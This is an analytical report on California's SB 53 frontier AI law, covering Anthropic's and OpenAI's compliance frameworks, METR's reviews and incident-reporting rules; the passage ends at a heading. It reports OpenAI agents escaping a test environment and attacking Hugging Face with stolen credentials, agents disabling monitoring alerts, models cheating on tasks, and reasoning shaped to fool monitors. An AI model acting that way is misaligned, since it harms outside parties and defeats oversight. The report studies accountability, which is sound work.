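Many large developers already had something like a frontier AI framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publishing frameworks for managing severe risks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. Google, Meta and xAI were among them. By the time SB 53 passed, Anthropic had its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. A company could therefore have tried to comply by retitling its existing policy.

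Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the new document would cover SB 53 and other regulation, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy, setting out what it considers best practice even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

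OpenAI did the same five months later, when it announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026). It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document applies parts of that approach to specific legal duties in California and Europe.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework | Frontier Compliance Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
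| Published | 19 December 2025 | 28 May 2026 |
| Other rules it serves | Other regulatory requirements | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI and loss of control | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Thresholds | A tiered system for evaluating capabilities | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation |
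| Voluntary policy kept | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework |

Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the SB 53 framework has a legal effect. The state can fine a large developer for departing from its framework, and the developer must publish a reason for any material change to it. Neither rule clearly applies to a voluntary policy. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified, but this holds only for commitments in the framework.

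Both companies have since revised their voluntary policies. The introduction to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework the same month, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Neither company hid the changes, but someone who checked only the SB 53 frameworks for amendments could have missed both.

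There is a reasonable case for the split. A company that risked a fine over every line of its safety policy would probably write a shorter, more cautious one, and the public would learn less about what its staff think they should do. The state also has some power over the voluntary policies, because SB 53 bans companies from making misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk.

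### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the statute's list but does not commit the company to very much. Its thresholds are its most specific part. For chemical and biological weapons, a model reaches Tier 2 when it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create a known threat. OpenAI measures that assistance against the tools available in 2021, so it can't discount a model's help because a rival's chatbot already offers the same. Tier 3 covers a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole process of making one without human help.

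OpenAI is also sensible about uncertain evidence. It treats the result of a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since users may later find better ways of drawing out its abilities. It says it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule the possibility out, though that statement does not commit it to doing so again.

The framework is much vaguer about what happens when a model reaches a tier. OpenAI attaches no particular safeguards to any tier. It says it will apply "appropriate" measures and will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless it reduces the risk further. This resembles the ban in the vetoed SB 1047, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable and gives no figure. An attorney general would find it hard to prove a breach unless OpenAI's own staff had concluded that the risk was unacceptable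 and the company released the model anyway.

Two other passages are loose in ways that matter under SB 53:

- OpenAI "may" ask outside experts to help assess risks or judge safeguards. It could use none at all and still be following its framework.
- The framework covers models used inside the company only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. The statute covers catastrophic risk from internal use generally.

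One OpenAI commitment goes beyond the California law. The company will document why a model's risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might stop holding. This is close to a safety case, which must also state its limits. But OpenAI does not commit to publishing the justification, so the public would see the test results and the decision but not necessarily the argument connecting them.

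European law also imposes a duty that SB 53 does not. Only for models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to reassess a model and update its report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined".

### Astra and the stricter voluntary rule

OpenAI's stricter rules are in its voluntary *Preparedness Framework*. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

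The difference became important on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown flaws in many strongly defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. The Frontier Governance Framework describes Tier 3 for cyberattacks in nearly the same way.

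The two documents identify the same danger but set different requirements. The Preparedness Framework requires protection while the model is still in the laboratory. Under the legal framework, a company using Astra internally would have to consider whether the model might evade oversight. Apart from the general security measures, it would not clearly have to consider whether an employee might misuse the model or a thief might copy it for an attack. OpenAI kept the stricter rule, but in a document that the state probably finds harder to enforce, and in that limited sense it loosened the commitment.

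OpenAI can reply that the Preparedness Framework and the new Frontier Governance Framework "together describe" its practices, as it writes in the new one. That sentence may help the attorney general more than OpenAI, since it supports an argument that the Preparedness Framework is still part of what the company published to comply. But a court could reject that argument, since OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its SB 53 framework.

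In practice OpenAI has recently done more than either document clearly required. Constantin reported that its new monitoring for Astra had a compute overhead of about 20%. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company temporarily paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and began to monitor all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, introduced safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI made these large changes voluntarily, after an incident, and can undo them unless it writes them into its legal framework.

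### What a transparency report looks like

One example of a transparency report is the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model that writes and runs code. OpenAI published it in the law's second month, and it later became part of a dispute.

The basic items are brief. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is dated 5 February and describes the model's purpose as long-running work that involves research, tools and complex tasks. On conditions of use, OpenAI explains in the full card that customers can choose which websites the agent may reach for each project. It warns them about leaked passwords, code with restrictive licences and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to hijack the model. The model mainly outputs code and text, and OpenAI's contact details are on its website.

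A large developer must then summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. OpenAI did this largely through its own categories. It treated the model as High in biology and applied the safeguards it already used for the GPT-5 family. It also treated the model as High in cybersecurity, a first for an OpenAI model, but did not rate it High in AI self-improvement.

These labels are quick to read but mean little without the Preparedness Framework, the only document that defines "High" and sets out its consequences. Since May, readers have also needed a third document, the framework OpenAI must legally follow, which has numbered tiers. OpenAI still rated Astra "Critical" in September, so anyone checking whether it kept its legal promises about Astra has to translate from one scale to the other.

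Developers must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 is unusually detailed on this because it includes a summary by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. To assess how well the model could do AI research, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests through the interface that customers use to connect to the model, with the model's reasoning visible.

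METR also disclosed that Anthropic did not pay for the work but could review and edit METR's text before METR approved the final version. Readers can therefore see that the evaluation was preliminary, that Anthropic supplied most of the evidence, and that it had a say in the wording. SB 53 requires none of these details. A single sentence saying that METR had evaluated the model might have satisfied the law, but it would have left a much better impression than the work justified.

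### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework, so the dispute was over its Preparedness Framework.

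According to Nolan, that framework requires special protections for a model with a high cybersecurity risk, to prevent it from, for example, deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the High category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered the requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the protections in place before releasing the model.

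OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra protections apply only when a high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the opinions of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

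Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, disagreed. He did not find the wording ambiguous and thought OpenAI should have either admitted that it hadn't followed its plan or changed the plan before the release. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

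That last point is hard for OpenAI to answer. The company conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was using substitutes while it developed better tests. Weak tests would not exempt OpenAI from protections if the framework requires them unless the company can show that the model lacks autonomy, but they would make protections easier to avoid if the framework requires them only once OpenAI has found autonomy. Much therefore depends on the burden of proof, and a company that writes its own framework can choose where to place it.

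A court would also have to decide how to read an ambiguous framework, and SB 53 contains no rule for doing so. Courts often resolve doubt about a contract against whoever wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but doubt about a law that imposes penalties in favour of the defendant. A framework has something in common with both. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, though it told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws.

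OpenAI could easily have avoided the problem under SB 53 by adding the condition about autonomy to its framework and publishing a short justification within 30 days. It could still have released the same model with the same safeguards. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". But even if he was right about the breach, a successful lawsuit would have penalized OpenAI for not amending its framework in time, and would not have shown that the model was unsafe.

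The dispute was of some use to outsiders. OpenAI had to state publicly which protections it had not applied, explain why, and admit that it couldn't measure the ability on which its answer depended. Before 2026, a company could have ignored the same accusation with little consequence. A careless answer was also riskier for OpenAI because SB 53 prohibits false claims about compliance. That rule covers OpenAI's statement that it was "confident" it had complied, though a reasonable belief held in good faith would protect the company.

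The Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, has no rule linking a model's cyber tier to protections against misalignment, the problem of a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend, so a dispute on the same grounds would now be harder to bring.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes much longer documents than SB 53 requires. Its risk reports, issued under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, cover all its relevant models over a period of months. The second, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests, and revised its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

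Anthropic has disclosed some problems that a company protecting its image would have left out. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several, including an instance in which AI agents ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic also disclosed that it had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training. This can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that reflects how it reaches its answers, which makes monitors that read the reasoning less reliable.

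The report's section on misalignment is organised as a safety case. Anthropic makes eight claims and supports several of them with narrower ones. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, such as acting harmfully without anyone noticing, and that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low. It also argues that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in some general way that nobody has found, and that its safeguards would probably contain much of what went wrong. It lists weaknesses in the argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

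Anthropic claims that unknown, severe and general misalignment is "very unlikely", based on four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. It says each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". It reaches the stronger conclusion by combining them, which works only if they don't share a flaw.

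Suppose each of the four lines of evidence would miss a dangerous model one time in five. If the misses were independent, all four would fail together about once in 625 times (0.2⁴ = 0.0016). But if a single cause could defeat all four, such as models that have always behaved well when they suspected a test, the chance that Anthropic had missed a dangerous model would stay at about one in five. These figures are only an illustration, but the large difference between them shows why a reviewer would want to know how independent the evidence is.

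### What METR concluded in October

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and the training meant to make the models behave well.

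They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. That is a more serious criticism than a disagreement over the rating, because even if the rating is correct, the same methods might give the same rating when the risk is higher.

The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also weakens with each new model. It resembles the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched in 2024. As it weakens, the developer has to rely on the safeguards and training that METR found less convincing. Testing a model's limits is getting harder too. In June, before the October review, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought the model was probably unable to automate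 research projects lasting several weeks.

The October reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, which made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for removing them, since an account of what a monitor missed could help someone evade it. The law requires developers to describe the kind of information they redact, but that description wouldn't have told the public that the removed examples made the monitoring look weaker.

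METR stated the limits of its review at the start. The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

METR had found a similar mismatch between evidence and conclusion earlier in the year. Anthropic argued in its February report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey about how people used them. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed only because of later evidence,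 including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), for which METR saw the unredacted text, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. But in both the May and October reviews, METR accepted the company's answer for reasons that the company's own document did not adequately establish. A legislator who read only the summary of either review would see that an outside expert agreed the risk was low, and could easily miss how little of that agreement came from the published evidence.

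By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but had found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Under SB 53, an outsider's disagreement with the company on that question has no legal effect.

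### How independent are the reviewers?

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside developers might start operating outside the developers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Under SB 53, the state receives only confidential summaries about internal models, so the study gives the public some information that the law does not. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it marked, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

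METR got deeper access to Anthropic in the autumn, but it could publish less of what it learned. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible and arguably responsible, but the redactions leave the public having to trust METR's judgement much as it would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's.

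In September, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do this job. The newsletter quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR is too small for the work and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take away.

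METR's published reviews are some evidence against the charge about social ties, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to call a client's central argument far from adequate. The objection about authority is much stronger, because METR can publish a criticism but can't make Anthropic delay a model, hand over a document or restore a redacted page.

Gyges was responding to a September essay in which Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the organisations that would begin similar work. OpenAI's protocols cover secure on-site workspace, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the evaluators' right to publish.

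The rules on conflicts address one of Gyges's complaints, but only at OpenAI. Neither company has given the evaluators any power to compel. If either company ended its arrangement, SB 53 would require it only to disclose the extent to which outsiders helped assess its next model.

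## Which incidents must be reported, and why was the Hugging Face attack not counted?

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state. The law recognises four kinds, and three of them count only once harm has happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without injuring anyone, and California's position was that the attack fell below the reporting threshold. Attorney General Rob Bonta later sued OpenAI over the attack under two much older laws.

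### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the four kinds in the same section as catastrophic risk.

| Kind of incident | What happens | Harm needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights | Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| Realised catastrophe | Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Most naturally read, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
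| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | None |

Under the rules on weights and loss of control, a single injury, such as a broken arm, is enough to require a report. But the incidents that AI models are most likely to cause, such as break-ins and data theft, rarely injure anyone. If a developer lost control of a model and it destroyed $900 million of property without hurting anyone, the damage would fall below the $1 billion threshold. The developer would not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model,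 the developer would have no duty to tell California until someone was injured.

Legislators narrowed the definition late in the bill's passage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September 2025 that they had limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". This fits badly with the bill's findings, in which legislators wrote that timely reports would inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". In the narrowed categories, developers have to report only after harm has occurred.

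SB 53's whistleblower rules define an incident more broadly, to include a theft of weights that damages property. A security engineer may therefore get special protection because their job is to prevent a kind of theft that the company doesn't have to report.

### How quickly must a developer report?

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Smaller frontier developers have the same duties, but only large ones can be fined for neglecting them.

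The 24-hour rule is weaker than it looks because it applies only to critical safety incidents, most of which involve harm that has already happened. If a model escaped its developer's control and began interfering with a hospital's equipment, the developer might not have to warn anyone under SB 53 until a patient was hurt. The rule works better when a first injury suggests that more will follow, or when the model has deceived its developer.

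It can also be hard to say when the 15 days begin. A company still investigating whether its model deceived it could argue that it has not yet discovered a critical safety incident.

New York and Illinois use the same definition as California, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary published by the legal think tank LawAI. Both states set a 72-hour deadline. California's deadlines vary with the severity of the incident, as do those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to CSIS.

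SB 1047 also had a 72-hour deadline, which the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips called "aggressive" in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Three days is a short time to explain a complicated failure, but SB 53 requires very little in the first report and lets developers file an amended one if they learn more, so a 72-hour limit would have put little burden on companies.

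### What happens to a report

Cal OES takes reports through an online portal run by its cybersecurity centre. Developers use it to submit incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from internal use, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. An incident report needs only the same few basic facts as New York's, such as the date and a short description.

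Members of the public can also report incidents, which matters because a victim may notice an attack before the developer does. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The public can't obtain the reports under the state's public records law. The July 2025 draft sent reports straight to the attorney general, but under the final law that office depends on Cal OES to pass them on.

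From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. There are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which company an incident involved, so the office may have to remove the details that would make the report useful. If few incidents meet the definition, the office will also have little to summarise.

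California could stop receiving even these reports if the federal government writes its own rules, because a federal standard that Cal OES accepts in place of SB 53's doesn't have to require any reports to the state.

### The attack and the state's position

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their closed testing environment and spent roughly two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They appear to have been looking for the answers to the test, and they accessed five customer datasets.

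Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. In September, Pho reported the state's position that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. If it had, then counting from Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI's announcement would have come within the 15-day deadline but too late for a 72-hour one.

### Applying the definition to the attack

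Three of the categories are easy to rule out. The rule on weights requires an injury, and nobody was hurt, so it would not apply even if the agents had reached a frontier model's weights. OpenAI did lose control of the agents, but the rule on loss of control also requires an injury. On the natural reading, no catastrophic risk had materialised, because the attack did not cause more than $1 billion in damage.

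It is hard to see how the attack fits that last category, because a catastrophic risk is a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and neither happened. A looser reading would count the attack because the definition includes models that carry out cyberattacks without human oversight or evade their developer's control. These agents did both, and some harm followed.

The remaining category is deception, where the state's reading is more open to question. Under it, OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if a frontier model had used deceptive techniques against the company to subvert its controls or monitoring, had done so outside an evaluation meant to elicit that behaviour, and had done so in a way that demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

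The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, so they almost certainly used a frontier model. The evaluation condition is probably met too. The attack began during a test, but as Arnold and Llerena point out, OpenAI designed that test to measure hacking on set tasks in a controlled environment, not to find out whether its agents would deceive it and attack a real company.

Deception is harder to establish. Arnold and Llerena think that trying to pass a test with stolen answers, after getting around the restrictions, might count, but they also give a more innocent reading, in which the agents used every available means to finish the task. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials, but that deceived Hugging Face's systems, and the law requires deception against the developer.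 Breaking out of a closed environment is not in itself deception. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the agents had concealed what they were doing from OpenAI, but the public did not know whether they had when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July.

Arnold and Llerena consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy, because the attack caused little financial damage and no injuries, far from the mass harm that the law is about. They may concede too much, because the law's test is what an incident demonstrates about the risk, and an attack that does little harm can be good evidence that a catastrophic one has become more likely. If OpenAI already knew that its models could hack unaided, the attack revealed little about their ability, but it still showed that hundreds of agents would attack an outside company that nobody had told them to attack.

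The state's reading looks doubtful if the agents hid anything important from OpenAI, and holds otherwise. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI has the agents' records. Arnold and Llerena object that developers don't have to report an incident until they have established contested facts, even though governments need the reports to establish those facts.

Some reporting threshold makes sense. Arnold and Llerena mention a METR study that found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model that was supposed to update a web app made a fake version and took a screenshot of that instead. If developers had to report every such trick, Cal OES would receive a flood of trivial reports, as California's working group had warned. Requiring increased catastrophic risk keeps these out. Requiring deception does less to separate serious incidents from trivial ones, since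 cheating on a web app may be more deceptive than openly breaking into a company.

Another episode fits the deception category better than the Hugging Face attack does. According to Boone's account of the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An agent that suppresses alerts misleads the people who rely on them. OpenAI could still dispute that the episode increased the risk of a catastrophe. Because incident reports are confidential, the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

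### Would the other laws have covered it?

The attack would not have counted under New York's RAISE Act either, because the act uses the same definition as SB 53. The act also wasn't in force in July, and it would not have covered the unreleased model if OpenAI had built and tested that model entirely outside New York.

The enrolled version of SB 1047 defined safety incidents much more broadly. They included a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Neither required an injury, but the incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model committing crimes with little human oversight.

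Both descriptions fit the attack. OpenAI's testers had asked the agents to solve set tasks, not to attack another company, and the measures meant to contain the agents had failed. Under the enrolled bill, OpenAI would probably have had to notify the attorney general. It could have argued that the attack only revealed an existing risk without increasing it, but that would have been a weak reason not to report, especially as the 72-hour period began once a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

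The RAISE bill of June 2025 used almost the same list but closed the gap that OpenAI might have exploited. An incident on the list counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not the incident itself had increased that risk.

| Text | Is harm necessary? | Ordinary deadline | Does it cover the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as enrolled | No | 72 hours | Probably |
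| RAISE as passed in June 2025 | No | 72 hours | Very probably, for models operating in New York |
| SB 53 | Yes, except for deception | 15 days | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI and the attack showed increased catastrophic risk |
| Final RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours | Same as SB 53, for models each law covers |

Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. The comparison supports him on incident reporting. A 72-hour notice would not have stopped the attack, but it would have given officials an early account of what happened and a legal basis for asking about similar cases.

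The public learned more from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures than an SB 53 report would have told Cal OES. In a longer report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its experimental models had also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. Even a compulsory report would have left out most of what Arnold and Llerena wanted to know, including how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and whether there had been earlier warnings.

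### From investigation to lawsuit

Bonta opened an investigation in September, and on 30 September his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. Duball writes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that reports had just emerged of a probable escalation in a separate investigation of OpenAI and other developers by the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency.

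California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only two laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision lets officials ask a court to end an interference with rights that a community shares. Counties have used public nuisance claims against makers of lead paint.

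Bonta did not sue under SB 53, and his introduction to the complaint doesn't mention it. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the ban on unlawful practices lets the state rely on violations of other statutes.

The omission is striking because Bonta's accusations closely resemble what SB 53 prohibits. He alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 lets him seek up to $1 million for each breach of a published framework or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

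One likely reason is that an SB 53 claim would have been harder to prove. OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures in its legal framework, which covers internal use only in some cases, so Bonta might have struggled to find a commitment that OpenAI had clearly broken. The internal policies he mentions may include documents outside that framework. For a claim over misleading statements, he would have had to connect OpenAI's assurances to catastrophic risk, and the company could have answered that it made them reasonably and in good faith.

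The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides only for fines, but Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, two defendants would owe $400,000 in civil penalties. Courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person misled, which could make the total far larger for a company with so many users.

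SB 53 doesn't block the suit. Its duties add to those under other laws, and it doesn't limit existing remedies. A developer can therefore still face a court order for conduct that SB 53 permits.

### Was the attack foreseeable?

Much of the case depends on what OpenAI should have expected. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

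Arnold and Llerena found it hard to imagine that OpenAI expected its agents to escape or mount such a sophisticated attack. This contradicts Bonta's view less than it seems to, because a company can be careless about something it didn't expect. Surprise is a poor defence if the earlier warnings were as clear as he alleges, but a better one if they were ambiguous and buried among thousands of routine logs.

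Bonta also criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards from its models during experiments. By itself this is a weak complaint, because a developer has to test a model without refusals and filters to learn how dangerous it is, and SB 1047's original test depended on developers doing this. The better criticism is of how OpenAI contained and monitored the models once the safeguards were off.

Bonta also claims that OpenAI's tests are a nuisance because they endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. He lists similar attacks identified since the Hugging Face one, on databases of code, public information websites and foreign government databases with sensitive health information. OpenAI will presumably answer that it has since changed how it tests, so there is no continuing nuisance for a court to end. Bonta would then need to show that the danger persists.

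### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Bonta's complaint. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures cover the same kind of event, at least 50 incidents, or about two-thirds of the total, had not been publicly disclosed. The totals don't show how serious the incidents were, because an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that broke into a government database could each count as one.

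Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. He says it answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) treats this alleged stonewalling as a central part of the case. If Bonta is right, the state had trouble getting the information even with a subpoena, a far stronger tool than SB 53's short reports.

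OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

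Pusateri's point about other laboratories is partly valid, since a company that looks for failures and publishes them can face a lawsuit that a less open rival avoids. But it doesn't rebut the accusation that OpenAI kept most of its incidents private, and the statement quoted by the Associated Press doesn't address the gap between 80 and 27. Under SB 53's current definition, OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report any of the 80.

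## Do any states require outside checks on what developers say?

Only Illinois requires outside checks, starting in 2028. Large frontier developers will then have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act and their own safety frameworks. California enacted two laws in September 2026 that set up official schemes for outside checkers, but SB 53 still doesn't require developers to hire one. In November, state officials proposed compulsory testing and a power to shut down dangerous models, which would need new legislation. The Trump administration opposes state AI laws but has obtained promises of outside audits from six companies.

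### The Illinois audit

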